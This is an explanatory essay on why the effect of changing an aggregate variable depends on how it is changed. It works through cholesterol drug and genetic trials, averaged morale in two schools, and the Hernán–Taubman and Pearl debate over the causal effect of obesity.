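Some of the children with three hours had two and a half hours of lessons and half an hour of volunteering, and the rest had an hour and a half each of lessons and school programmes. None of the children with two and a half hours could have reached either pattern by adding half an hour of any one activity, so going from two and a half hours to three always meant a different set of activities.

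Averaged over all the levels, the estimated effect of a marginal increase in the total was −0.040 standard deviations of skill. Using only the congruent comparisons more than doubled this estimate, to −0.087. At 2.5 hours, the same restriction changed the estimate from 0.103 to −0.237. There were no congruent comparisons at three hours, so the second average omits that step.

The standard errors of the two averages are 0.035 and 0.063, so neither average is clearly different from zero. Caetano and colleagues reply that both calculations use the same children and scores, so the estimates differ only because they include different comparisons. That is a fair defence of the point about method, but it doesn't show that removing the swaps would move the estimate in the same direction, or by as much, in another group of children.

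Even with the swaps removed, enrichment had no single effect. The congruent differences ranged from −0.762 to 0.752, depending on which activity rose and what the child was already doing. Their average, −0.087, reflects the researchers' decision to give common combinations more weight. Similarly, when neither part may fall in the cholesterol model, the effect still depends on which part rises.

Caetano and colleagues also compared children who had some enrichment with children who had none. A child with no activities has none to give up, so this comparison can't involve swapping one activity for another, and researchers can make it knowing only the total. The children with some enrichment scored 0.167 lower on average (standard error 0.068). This figure still averages over whatever activities those children did, and it doesn't show whether the parents of a child with two hours a week should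 add a third.

Something outside the total may also have to fall. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, divide a person's day into hours of work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24. An extra hour of work has to come out of the other activities, so nobody can isolate the effect on health of working more from the effect of exercising or sleeping less. They ask what would make a change that raised exercise and cut work count as an intervention on exercise. One answer is that the person meant to exercise more, but Janzing and Garrido Mejia find this unsatisfactory because people don't always understand their own motives. The same question arises for an extra half-hour of lessons, because even if the child keeps up every other activity in the total, the half-hour has to come out of sleep, play or something else.

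### Two averages that each drive the other

In the cholesterol model, the size and sign of the effect depend on the shares, but cholesterol clearly affects heart disease and not the reverse. Someone who sees only the total and the score can't establish even that direction by experiment. A model with an arrow from the total to the score predicts a rise of 0.5 in the score where raising LDL alone gives 2, as above. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a model with the opposite arrow also fails. In the observed data, people whose score is one unit higher have a total one sixth of a unit higher, so this model predicts that raising the score by 1 will raise the total by one sixth. But raising LDL by half a unit raises the score by 1 and the total by a half. If every action that shifts a variable's average by the right amount counts as an intervention on that variable, neither arrow fits.

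Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a system of four variables in which both arrows fit, each for a different person. X₁ causes Y₁, which always equals it, and Y₂ causes X₂, which always equals it. Suppose that in one school the teachers' morale (Y₁) follows the pupils' (X₁), while in another the pupils' morale (X₂) follows the teachers' (Y₂). The local authority looks only at the average morale of pupils across the two schools and the average morale of teachers.

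An official who can act only in the first school raises the pupils' morale there by 2 points. The pupils' average goes up by 1, and the teachers' morale in that school follows, which raises the teachers' average by 1. When she raises the teachers' morale directly, the pupils' average doesn't change. She concludes that pupils' morale drives teachers' morale. Her colleague, who can act only in the second school, runs the same two experiments there and finds the opposite. Neither has made a mistake. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the causal direction between two such averages depends on which actions are available, not on the system alone.

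An official who can act in both schools can raise pupils' morale by 2 + c in the first school and lower it by c in the second, for any number c. The pupils' average then rises by 1, whatever c is, and the teachers' average changes by 1 + c/2. If c is 0, morale rises by 2 in the first school only, and the teachers' average rises by 1. If c is −2, morale rises by 2 in the second school only, and the teachers' average stays the same. If c is −4, morale falls by 2 in the first school and rises by 4 in the second, and the teachers' average falls by 1. Following the instruction "Raise pupils' morale by a point" can therefore have any effect on the teachers, just as raising the total by a unit could have any effect on the heart.

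Jørgensen and colleagues also construct a reversal of cause and effect between two ordinary variables that are not averages. They have to assume that every available action changes both variables at once, by amounts chosen to imitate a causal arrow in the wrong direction. For averages, the reversal occurs without such an artificial assumption if one official is responsible for the first school and another for the second.

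## Comparing different ways of changing cholesterol

Neither the two officials nor the investigators who tested the two cholesterol pills could tell from their own results that another experiment would give a different answer. A larger trial would not have helped the investigators, because enrolling more patients only gives a more precise measurement of the effect of one pill, at one dose, over a few years.

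Researchers have to compare several ways of changing a variable X to find out whether the method matters for an outcome. If only the amount of X matters, any two methods that change X equally should change the outcome equally. Cholesterol is a good test case because doctors have lowered it with diets and several kinds of drugs, and some people have genes that keep it low all their lives.

### The effect of a drug and the effect of its target

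After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected suppressing the extra beats to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), investigators first gave patients a drug and kept only those in whom it suppressed the beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats but increased deaths.

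The drugs suppressed patients' extra heartbeats but also had other effects, so the trial could not separate the effect of suppression from the rest. Berzuini and Bernardinelli (2026), in *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research*, give three explanations that fit the result and lead to different next steps. Extra beats may cause sudden death while the drugs kill by another route, in which case a drug without that side effect could save lives. The way these drugs suppress the beats may cause the harm, so that any drug working the same way would be dangerous. Or damaged heart muscle may cause both the extra beats and the deaths, and then suppressing the beats by any means would achieve nothing.

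A trial can also hide a benefit. In an invented example from the same paper, a new drug raises the share of patients with controlled blood pressure from 20 to 80 per cent, yet 9.2 per cent of patients have a heart attack or similar event with or without it. Among comparable patients who never take the drug, the risk is 6 per cent for those with controlled blood pressure and 10 per cent for the others. If blood pressure itself is responsible for that gap, some harmless way of controlling it in 80 per cent of patients would bring the risk down to

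.8 × 6 + .2 × 10 = 6.8 per cent.

The drug's other effects must then add 2.4 percentage points, which exactly cancels the benefit. Anyone who saw only the trial would find 9.2 per cent in both groups, as they would if blood pressure made no difference.

Testing a second drug helps if there is independent evidence that its side effects are small. Suppose a trial shows that the second drug lowers the risk by 3 to 5 percentage points, and other studies limit its side effects to 1 point in either direction. The target then accounts for a fall of 2 to 6 points. If the side effects could be as large as 4 points in either direction, the range runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 1, and the direction of the target's effect is uncertain.

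### Drugs and genes that lower LDL

Different drugs change LDL by different amounts, so researchers compare their effects per unit of change. These effects on risk usually multiply. If each fall of 1 millimole per litre (about 39 mg/dL) multiplies the risk of a heart attack by .77, a drug that lowers LDL by 20 mg/dL multiplies it by about .87, and one that lowers LDL by 60 mg/dL multiplies it by about .67. The second drug prevents far more heart attacks, but both have the same effect per unit.

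If the effects per unit differ, something besides the size of the change in X must affect the outcome. The two drugs may have changed different parts of X, one of them may have affected the outcome by a route that bypasses X, or the trials may have differed in their patients or length. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

Statins lower LDL by blocking HMGCR, an enzyme that cells use to make cholesterol. An early trial followed 4,444 patients with heart disease for a median of 5.4 years, during which 431 patients on simvastatin and 622 on placebo had a major coronary event. On its own, this result could be due to any of simvastatin's effects.

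In 2016, Silverman and colleagues compared different ways of lowering LDL. 2 Minute Medicine's *Reducing LDL-C reduces subsequent cardiovascular risk* summarises their analysis of 49 trials with 312,175 participants. For each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL, the risk of a major vascular event was multiplied by 0.77 with statins and by 0.75 with established non-statin treatments. These figures are very close, but the trials cover fifty years and did not all count the same events, so part of the agreement could be chance.

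Ference and colleagues (2016) compared genetic variants that affect LDL, using data on 112,772 people from 14 studies. Some people inherit variants near the gene for HMGCR that lower their LDL slightly, much as a weak statin would. Others inherit variants near the gene for PCSK9, a protein that a newer class of drugs blocks. Parents pass on these variants more or less at random, so researchers can compare the groups much as if people had been randomly assigned to them, an approach called Mendelian randomisation.

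Ference and colleagues scored each person's LDL-lowering variants in PCSK9 and HMGCR, weighted by strength, and split the participants at the median of each score. Those with higher PCSK9 scores had LDL 4.2 mg/dL lower than the rest and an 8.4 per cent lower risk of a heart attack or death from heart disease (odds ratio .916). For HMGCR, the differences were 3.2 mg/dL and 6.6 per cent (odds ratio .934). Both sets of variants have the same odds ratio for a 10 mg/dL fall in LDL, since .916 to the power 10/4.2 and .934 to the power 10/3.2 are both .81. People with high scores on both had an even lower risk, by about as much as the two separate effects would predict.

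The genetic and drug estimates agree less well. The genetic odds ratio of .81 for 10 mg/dL corresponds to about .44 for 39 mg/dL, a much stronger effect than the .77 in the statin trials. Ference and colleagues expected such a gap, because the variants lower LDL from birth and the drugs only for a few years, usually late in life. Two patients with an LDL of 100 today can have very different LDL histories, and these seem to affect their arteries. "Lower LDL by 10 mg/dL" therefore leaves out something important unless it includes a duration.

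They still inferred that statins and PCSK9 inhibitors would have equal effects per unit of cholesterol reduction, since both act over similar periods. The first large trial of a PCSK9 inhibitor, evolocumab, supported part of this inference. All of the patients were already taking statins. Over a median of 2.2 years, 9.8 per cent of those on evolocumab had a cardiovascular event, compared with 11.3 per cent of those on placebo.

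### When several means share a route

Berzuini and Bernardinelli point out that these comparisons don't show that lowering LDL protects the heart whatever the means, because the treatments also share a mechanism. They increase the receptors on liver cells that remove LDL from the blood. Statins make the liver produce more of these receptors, PCSK9 inhibitors keep the body from destroying them, and the other established treatments in Silverman's analysis also work mainly by increasing them. If the receptors protected the heart in some other way, and each treatment increased receptors and lowered LDL in proportion, all the treatments would show the same benefit per unit of LDL lowered even if lowering LDL did nothing.

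Suppose a teacher notices that her pupils are more alert when she opens the windows or turns on a fan that draws in outside air. Both methods cool the room, and both bring in fresh air. Even if the gain in alertness per degree of cooling is the same for both, she can't tell whether the cause is the lower temperature or the fresh air. She could test this with an air conditioner that only recirculates indoor air, because it would cool the room without bringing in fresh air.

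The equivalent test for LDL uses a treatment that lowers it without changing the receptors. If LDL itself harms the heart, this treatment should help as much as a statin per unit of LDL reduction. It should not help at all if a statin's benefit comes entirely from its effect on the receptors.

This worry matters in practice because statins slightly raise the risk of diabetes. In a pooled analysis of 20 trials with 129,170 participants, starting a statin or taking a stronger one raised the odds of diabetes by 12 per cent. In Ference's data, the odds ratios for diabetes per 10 mg/dL of lower LDL were again nearly identical, at 1.13 for HMGCR variants and 1.11 for PCSK9 variants. Berzuini and Bernardinelli consider four explanations and work out what each predicts.

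| What raises the risk of diabetes | HMGCR and PCSK9 variants, for an equal fall in LDL | Lowering LDL with receptors unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Low LDL itself | similar risk | risk rises |
| Cells taking up more cholesterol through extra receptors | similar risk | no rise by this mechanism |
| Weight gain from both kinds of variant | similar risk, if the weight gains are similar | no rise, if weight stays the same |
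| Something specific to HMGCR | risk rises for HMGCR only | no rise by this mechanism |

The genetic data are strong evidence that the last explanation is not complete, because PCSK9 variants carry the risk too. They don't distinguish between the other three. Ference and colleagues found that PCSK9 variants had no relation to body weight, which makes weight gain look less likely, but a later study of four PCSK9 variants found that carriers were slightly heavier. Variants of the LDL receptor gene don't distinguish between the three either, because they change the receptors and LDL together.

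The answer matters for drug design. If extra receptors cause the diabetes and low LDL protects the heart, a drug that lowered LDL by another route could protect the heart without causing diabetes, but no such drug can exist if low LDL itself causes the diabetes. Berzuini and Bernardinelli propose looking for genetic variants that lower LDL without affecting receptors, and comparing their odds ratio for diabetes with 1.11, the figure for PCSK9, and with 1.00, which would mean no effect. They don't identify any suitable variants. Even a clear result could mislead, because variants that reduce LDL production might also increase liver fat, which could itself cause diabetes.

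### A diet that lowered total cholesterol

The closest real counterpart to the diets in Spirtes and Scheines's example is the Minnesota Coronary Experiment, a double-blind trial that ran from 1968 to 1973 in a nursing home and six state mental hospitals. Its investigators randomly assigned 9,570 residents to a diet high in saturated fat or to one that replaced much of that fat with corn oil, which is rich in linoleic acid. They published only part of their results. In *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues (2016) recovered much of the rest from magnetic tapes and paper files.

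One of the trial's leaders, Ancel Keys, had already worked out how fats affect cholesterol. As *Linoleic Acid* explains, his equation used total cholesterol because laboratories did not yet routinely measure LDL and HDL:

change in cholesterol = 2.7 × change in saturated fat − 1.3 × change in polyunsaturated fat,

with cholesterol in mg/dL and fats as percentages of calories. The corn-oil diet cut saturated fat from 18.5 to 9.2 per cent of calories and raised linoleic acid, the main polyunsaturated fat, from about 3.4 to 13.2 per cent. The equation therefore predicts a change of 2.7 × (−9.3) − 1.3 × 9.8, or about −38 mg/dL, which is 18 per cent of the residents' average starting level of 208. The cholesterol of residents who ate almost every meal did fall by 18 per cent.

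The investigators could thus predict very accurately how the diet would change total cholesterol, but not how it would affect the residents' health. Among the 2,355 who ate the study diets for at least a year, cholesterol fell by 13.8 per cent on corn oil and by 1.0 per cent on the control diet. In the trial as a whole, the corn oil did not reduce deaths. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* quotes the investigators' 1989 report, in which the rate of heart attack and sudden death was 27.2 per 1,000 person-years with corn oil and 25.7 without it.

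The two groups' cholesterol differed by about 26 mg/dL. If all of that was LDL, and if lowering it had the same effect as in the statin trials, the corn-oil group should have had about 16 per cent fewer events, but it had about 6 per cent more. However, the residents stayed in the trial for only about 15 months on average. Each group had roughly 150 events, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 15 per cent fewer events to 30 per cent more. The Minnesota result is disappointing for the diet, but it does not prove that lowering cholesterol with corn oil is worse than lowering it with a statin.

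Ramsden and colleagues also found that each 30 mg/dL fall in a resident's cholesterol was associated with a 22 per cent higher risk of death. This figure comes from the 2,355 residents in both groups and doesn't estimate the diet's effect. The association was just as strong in the control group, where diet lowered few people's cholesterol, and it appeared only among residents aged 65 and over. Illness can both lower cholesterol and cause death, which would produce this pattern whatever the diet did. Adjusting for changes in weight and blood pressure, as signs of frailty, barely changed the estimate, but these two signs can't capture every illness.

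Other trials of the same kind of diet were no more encouraging. The Sydney Diet Heart Study enrolled 458 men with recent heart trouble. According to *Analysis of 26 Studies of the Impact of Coconut Oil*, cholesterol fell by 37.4 mg/dL in the men who switched to safflower oil and by 15.5 mg/dL in the others, but 17.6 per cent of the safflower group died, compared with 11.8 per cent of the others. *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health* warns that this study had many weaknesses. Ramsden and colleagues pooled five such trials with 10,808 participants and estimated that deaths from heart disease were 13 per cent higher among those on the oils, with a confidence interval from 17 per cent lower to 54 per cent higher.

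Rubenstein and colleagues explained conflicting diet trials by supposing that some diets changed LDL and others HDL. That explanation doesn't fit these trials well, because replacing saturated fat with linoleic acid does lower LDL, as Ramsden and colleagues note. The oils may have done some harm through a route other than cholesterol, or the trials may have been too short and small to show a benefit. The control diet in the Minnesota trial also contained a good deal of trans fat, which is bad for the heart, but that should have made the corn oil look better. So cholesterol fell without the expected benefit in the real trials, as in the textbook example, but nobody has shown that the reason is the same.

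### Drugs that raise HDL

People with low HDL cholesterol have more heart disease, and a recent review, *Genetic determinants of lipid metabolism in cardioprotection*, still lists low HDL among the significant risk factors. If HDL protects the heart, as it does in the stylised example, raising it should prevent heart attacks. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL (Barter 2009, *Lessons learned from the Investigation of Lipid Level Management*), so a drug that blocks it raises HDL and lowers LDL at once. In rabbits, blocking CETP slowed the build-up of plaque in the arteries.

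*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported a trial of one such drug in 15,067 patients, all of whom also took a statin. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72.1 per cent and lowered LDL by 24.9 per cent. A patient who started with an LDL of 80 and an HDL of 50 would have gone to about 60 and 86. In the simple model from the last section, where heart disease is 2 × LDL − HDL, that would lower heart disease from 110 to about 34. Going by the statin figures, the fall in LDL alone should have cut cardiovascular events by about 13 per cent.

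Instead, the patients on torcetrapib had 25 per cent more cardiovascular events and a 58 per cent higher risk of death from any cause. The trial was meant to last an average of four and a half years, but it stopped in December 2006 after a median of 550 days. In a separate imaging trial described in HCPLive's *The HDL-C Conundrum*, torcetrapib raised HDL by 61 per cent and lowered LDL by 20 per cent but did not slow the growth of plaque.

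Besides changing cholesterol, torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that the patients whose blood pressure rose most had a lower death rate than those whose blood pressure rose less, which counts against the obvious explanation that the drug did harm by raising blood pressure. But patients with larger changes in potassium or bicarbonate, which aldosterone also affects, died more often. Barter and colleagues regarded the mechanism of harm as unknown and could not exclude the possibility that blocking CETP is itself harmful. As in CAST, the patients took a single drug that did several things at once.

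Only trials of other CETP inhibitors could separate torcetrapib's own side effects from the effects of blocking CETP. Of the next three to reach large outcome trials, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib did not reduce cardiovascular events, and anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by about 9 per cent. None of the three increased deaths as torcetrapib had, which suggests that much of the harm was particular to torcetrapib. But their benefits were far smaller than one would expect if HDL protected the heart as strongly as the observational studies imply.

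Other ways of raising HDL have given similar results. Niacin, a B vitamin, raises HDL and lowers LDL somewhat, but two large trials, AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE, found that adding it to a statin did not reduce cardiovascular events. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues found that people with a genetic variant that raises HDL without changing LDL had no fewer heart attacks than people without it. The simplest explanation is that the amount of cholesterol in HDL is mostly a marker of other things that affect the heart, such as weight and exercise, and that raising it does little by itself.

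If HDL does nothing, the score in the simple model becomes 2 × LDL. A one-unit rise in total cholesterol then adds 2 if it comes from LDL and 0 if it comes from HDL, so the effect still depends on how the total is raised. A rise in the total can also improve the score if LDL falls while HDL rises by more. For example, raising HDL by 2 and lowering LDL by 1 raises the total by 1 and takes 2 off the score. The instruction "lower your total cholesterol" is as ambiguous as before, but following it by lowering HDL would waste effort instead of directly harming the heart.

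### What LDL cholesterol is made of

Replacing total cholesterol with its parts and aiming at LDL cholesterol still leaves a goal stated over a macro-variable. *Ezetimibe and Improving Cardiovascular Outcomes* defines LDL cholesterol as the mass of cholesterol that LDL particles carry, which is the number of particles multiplied by the average amount each carries. A thousand particles carrying 10 units each and 1,250 particles carrying 8 units each give the same LDL cholesterol.

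The difference may affect the arteries. According to *Atherosclerosis Development and Progression*, small, dense LDL particles are the most harmful kind because they enter the artery wall more easily, stay there longer and oxidise more readily. Many small particles could therefore do more damage than fewer large ones carrying the same total cholesterol. Doctors can estimate the number of particles by measuring apolipoprotein B (apoB), a protein found on every particle in the harmful family that includes LDL. *Concordance‐discordance between apolipoprotein B and lipid biomarkers* explains that LDL cholesterol and apoB usually rise and fall together because most of these particles are LDL, so it has been hard to show that measuring apoB as well adds anything.

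CETP inhibitors help to separate the effects of LDL cholesterol and apoB because they change the two by different amounts. Obicetrapib, the newest, lowers LDL cholesterol by 35 to 40 per cent when patients take it without another new drug, according to Fierce Biotech's *NewAmsterdam's stock rises on early sign cholesterol drug improves cardiovascular outcomes*. In *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*, a pooled analysis by Nicholls, Nelson and colleagues (2025), it lowered apoB by only 21.7 per cent. A 2017 genetic study by Ference's group found that when variants near the genes for CETP and HMGCR occurred together, LDL cholesterol fell by more than apoB, and the risk of heart disease fell in line with apoB. If that holds for drugs, lowering LDL cholesterol by 10 mg/dL with a CETP inhibitor reduces the risk of heart disease less than lowering it by the same amount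 with a statin.

The pooled analysis compared 1,922 patients on obicetrapib with 962 on placebo, and those on the drug had fewer coronary events, a difference that appeared after about six months. Most of the evidence comes from a small number of events over a short time, and the drug's developer published the analysis. Obicetrapib also lowers LDL cholesterol and apoB, raises HDL, and cuts lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, by about a third. Patients' levels of all four were associated with their later risk, so the analysis can't identify which change helped.

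Genetic studies had long pointed to lipoprotein(a) as a cause of heart disease. But Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, reports that pelacarsen, a drug that lowers it, did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events in a trial of 8,323 patients with high levels and existing cardiovascular disease. Lipoprotein(a) may still be a cause. Genetic variants that keep it low do so from birth, which the drug could not reproduce. The drug may have lowered it too late in life, after the arteries were damaged, or by too little, or the trial may have been too short.

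Companies first developed CETP inhibitors to raise HDL, but doctors now discuss them mainly as a way to lower LDL. In *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*, Buzby (2025) reports a cardiologist's case for using them in high-risk patients who can't reach their LDL targets by other means. In September 2026, the European Commission became the first regulator to approve the CETP inhibitor obicetrapib for high cholesterol. It required the developer to submit further evidence of efficacy, including the final results of the PREVAIL trial, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia* (2026).

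PREVAIL has enrolled more than 9,000 patients and counts heart attacks, strokes and deaths. According to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*, the company expects interim results in early 2027 and, if the trial doesn't stop then, completion by the end of that year. If the patients benefit as much per unit of LDL cholesterol as patients on statins do, how LDL is lowered will matter less than the 2017 genetic study suggests. If they benefit less, and in proportion to the fall in apoB, "lower your LDL" will need the same correction as "lower your cholesterol".

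## Whether the means must be named: the dispute over the effect of obesity

Researchers who compare statins with CETP inhibitors assume that lowering LDL has an effect that several drugs can help them measure. Some epidemiologists reject that assumption. They argue that researchers can't speak of the effect of a variable like LDL or body mass index (BMI) without first saying how it would be changed. Most of the argument has been about obesity.

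Many observational studies had found that obesity greatly raises the risk of death. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that these studies don't specify which interventions on BMI they are comparing. They argued that different ways of changing a person's BMI may lead to different mortality, even if the resulting BMI is the same.

### Three trials and one number

*Paper 1* (Jones, 2024) summarises the thought experiment from which the argument starts. Researchers run three randomised trials, of an exercise programme, a diet, and both together, each with a control group that carries on as usual. All three programmes lower BMI and mortality, but mortality falls by different amounts. Each trial measures the effect of its own programme, not the effect of obesity. A health department could simply choose the programme that prevents the most deaths.

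Another team then takes records of people's BMI, habits and deaths, adjusts for risk factors, and reports a single figure for the effect of obesity on mortality. Hernán and Taubman ask how an observational study could answer a question that three randomised trials left open. The analysts must either assume that every way of changing BMI has the same effect on mortality, which is unlikely, or have in mind a complicated intervention that changes the causes of BMI in proportion to how common they are among people who aren't obese. Nobody could carry out that intervention, because some people are thin from running or eating little, but others are thin because they smoke, have had stomach surgery or have cancer, and reproducing the mixture would mean making some obese people ill.

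The assumption that Hernán and Taubman say these studies violate is called consistency. Write Y(a) for the outcome a person would have if somebody set their treatment to a. Consistency requires that

if a person's actual treatment is a, then their actual outcome is Y(a).

Researchers rely on consistency whenever they use what happened to people to predict what an intervention would do. Suppose a woman has a BMI of 24 because she cycles to work, and she lives to 85. By consistency, she would also have lived to 85 if somebody had set her BMI to 24. But if they had done it by getting her to smoke, she might have died at 70. "Her outcome at a BMI of 24" therefore doesn't refer to a single outcome.

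An unspecified intervention also makes it harder to compare like with like. To estimate the effect of cycling, analysts have to adjust for whatever leads people to cycle and also affects their survival. To estimate the effect of having a BMI of 24, however people reached it, they have to do the same for exercise, diet, smoking, surgery and illness. With so many factors, some combinations will include only obese people or no obese people, which leaves no comparison group. Hernán and Taubman conclude that research meant to inform policy should study things people can change, such as diet, instead of BMI.

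### Pearl's reply

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do notation, replied in a 2015 post on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, which he later developed into the article *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). He accuses Hernán and Taubman of confusing a state with the actions that might bring it about. "Had her BMI been 24" describes a state, and cycling and smoking are ways of reaching it.

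In Pearl's models, a function computes each variable from its direct causes. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged, and the effect on the outcome can then be calculated. Consistency is a theorem in these models, because if X already equals x, replacing its function with the constant x changes no value in the model, including the outcome. Philosophers who interpret "had A been true" as a claim about the closest possible world in which A is true get the same result, since no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. Pearl says consistency has to be assumed only in the framework that epidemiologists adopted from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, where x always stands for a treatment that somebody gives.

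Pearl therefore takes P(death | do(obesity = x)) to be independent of diet and exercise. It describes what would happen if "Lady Nature" set a person's obesity to x without changing anything a doctor would have to change to achieve it. He does not object to studying particular means, through P(death | do(diet = z)) or the risk among people who reach a certain weight on diet z, but he regards these as different quantities.

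He also explains why anyone would want to know an effect that no available action produces. Governments can't set how much people smoke, but they can restrict cigarette advertising. Researchers could use changes in advertising to estimate the effect of smoking on cancer, and would rather know that than the effect of the adverts. People in different countries respond differently to adverts, while the biological effect of smoking is much the same everywhere, so knowing it helps to assess taxes, bans and school lessons. If smoking had no effect on cancer, none of these policies could reduce cancer by reducing smoking.

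Pearl uses tyre pressure as a comparison from physics. A mechanic can change the pressure only by changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, and each of these has its own side effects. Drivers still talk about how tyre pressure affects the ride without mentioning any of them. He adds that by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, because drugs that lower it by the same amount can have different results.

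### Side effects, and the choice between fat and muscle

Dong's account of a well-defined intervention helps to test this reply because it requires both a well-defined effect of interest and an intervention suited to identifying that effect. Smoking is unsuitable for finding out what weight does, since it damages the lungs independently of its effect on weight. Whether weight has a single effect is a separate question, and Hernán and Taubman's examples raise both problems.

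Pearl's reply works well against the objection from side effects. He says that denying obesity has effects of its own because some interventions have side effects is like denying that stars move because telescopes are imperfect. A researcher who knows how smoking harms the lungs can model that path separately from the path through weight. Doctors needed the same kind of separation in CAST, between suppressing extra heartbeats and the drugs' other effects.

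The reply does much less to address differing realisations. A man who is 1.80 metres tall with a BMI of 30 weighs 97.2 kilograms. To lower his BMI to 25 without changing his height, Lady Nature has to remove 16.2 kilograms. She can do it without drugs, hunger or scalpels, but the weight still has to come from fat, muscle or both. (She could also keep his weight the same and make him 1.97 metres tall.) Pearl defines the effect by a "minimal" intervention, but that doesn't settle the choice, because losing 16.2 kilograms of fat changes his BMI by the same amount as losing 16.2 kilograms of muscle.

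Replacing a function with a constant doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because BMI is defined in terms of weight and height, just as total cholesterol is defined in terms of LDL and HDL. Weight or height has to change as well, and do(BMI = 25) doesn't specify which, or what kind of weight.

Pearl partly accepts this. In the 2015 post, Lady Nature raises BMI by one unit, and he assumes in brackets some agreement on the measurements that make up obesity. In the 2018 article, she instead raises the fat content of a certain muscle by 1 per cent, a change in a micro-variable. He also grants that BMI is only a coarse proxy and that obesity should ideally be a vector, a list of many separate quantities. Setting the whole vector avoids the objection about realisations, but the studies that Hernán and Taubman criticised reported an effect of BMI.

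Elsewhere in the article, Pearl says that partly specified actions, such as "paint the wall red or blue", lead to a range of values instead of a unique one unless further assumptions are added. Setting the man's BMI to 25 is an action of this kind. It could leave him with 12 kilograms of fat and 69 of everything else, or 28 and 53, or any other pair that adds up to 81. By Pearl's rules, then, the effect of setting his BMI to 25 is a range, which is also the answer Spirtes and Scheines preferred for total cholesterol.

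His appendix unintentionally makes the same distinction. It reprints a Wikipedia passage about cholesterol to show that scientists describe the body by which substances are present, not by how anyone controls them. The passage does explain what causes heart disease without mentioning diets or drugs, but it needs to name the parts of cholesterol. It starts with abnormal cholesterol levels and immediately corrects this to high LDL and low HDL, which it calls the more proper description.

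The tyre comparison works because the wheel responds to the pressure itself, whether somebody pumped in more air or left the car in the sun. Artery walls may respond to blood pressure in roughly the same way. Body weight also has some effects like this, such as the load it puts on a ladder. Mortality probably doesn't respond to BMI this way, because fat and muscle affect the body differently.

VanderWeele takes a position between the two sides. He agrees with Pearl that a hypothetical intervention only specifies a state, and that nobody has to say which action would produce it. But he thinks the state must still determine each person's outcome, or at least its probabilities. Pearl reports VanderWeele's example of a town's temperature, which could hardly be different unless the wind, the air pressure and the temperature in neighbouring towns were different too, and replies that one should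 hold all of those fixed and change only the temperature. One can at least imagine doing that, because the wind is not part of what the temperature consists of. But BMI is calculated from weight and height, so one cannot even imagine changing it while holding both fixed.

### An average over versions

If a variable has several versions with different effects, researchers can still ask what happens on average when people each receive the version they would in fact receive. VanderWeele and Hernan define this average using Y(a, k), the outcome under version k of treatment a. Let K(a) be the version a person would receive if assigned to a. Then Y(a) is short for Y(a, K(a)), which has one value for each person even if the versions differ in their effects. So the woman's outcome if she lost weight means her outcome if she lost it in the way she would have chosen.

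Across a population, the average of Y(a) is the sum over versions of

(share of people who would receive version k) × (their average outcome under it).

Researchers can estimate this without knowing who received which version. A trial that randomly assigns people to lose weight or not, and lets them choose how, estimates it directly. In an observational study, researchers have to adjust for the usual confounders and for anything that affects both whether people receive the treatment and which version they receive, even if it affects the outcome only through the treatment and its version.

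An invented example shows what happens when different ways of losing weight have different effects on the risk of death. Two firms, one of which has a gym, each employ 1,000 obese people, who are equally healthy otherwise. Anyone who stays obese has a 10 per cent risk of dying over the next 20 years. People who lose weight do it either by exercising, which lowers the risk to 5 per cent, or by taking up smoking, which raises it to 13 per cent.

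| | Firm with a gym | Firm without a gym |
|---|---|---|
| Obese staff | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staff who lose weight | 800 | 200 |
| … by exercising | 720 | 20 |
| … by smoking | 80 | 180 |
| Risk of death among those who lose weight | 5.8% | 12.2% |

Of the 1,000 people who lose weight across both firms, 740 exercise and 260 smoke, so their risk is .74 × 5 + .26 × 13, or about 7.1 per cent. That is 2.9 points lower than the risk for those who stay obese. This difference correctly estimates how much the people who lost weight benefited, but not how much everybody would benefit on average if they all lost weight. In that case, the risk would be 5.8 per cent at the firm with a gym and 12.2 per cent at the other, which averages 9 per cent, so the benefit would be only 1 point.

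The two figures differ because the gym makes people more likely to lose weight and also more likely to do it by exercising. An analyst who compares people within each firm and then averages the two firms will get 9 per cent, without knowing who exercised and who smoked. But she has to think of adjusting for the firm, and she would miss it if she looked only for things that affect health directly, since a gym doesn't affect the health of people who don't use it.

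Suppose the gym then closes, and its former users start to lose weight in the same ways as the staff at the other firm. If everyone lost weight now, the risk of death would be 12.2 per cent, so losing weight would raise it by 2.2 points, even though exercise and smoking have the same effects as before. For this reason, VanderWeele and Hernan warn that "treatment is on average better than control" is ambiguous, because it always depends on the current policies for assigning versions.

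Some people need to know that average. A patient who needs an operation but can't choose the surgeon wants to know how patients do across all the surgeons she might get, and a health service can't ask its best surgeon to do every operation. Similarly, *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* treats donor livers of differing quality as versions of one treatment, while going without a transplant has only one version. But an average over the treadmill and cigarettes is of little use to the obese employees, because they can choose between them.

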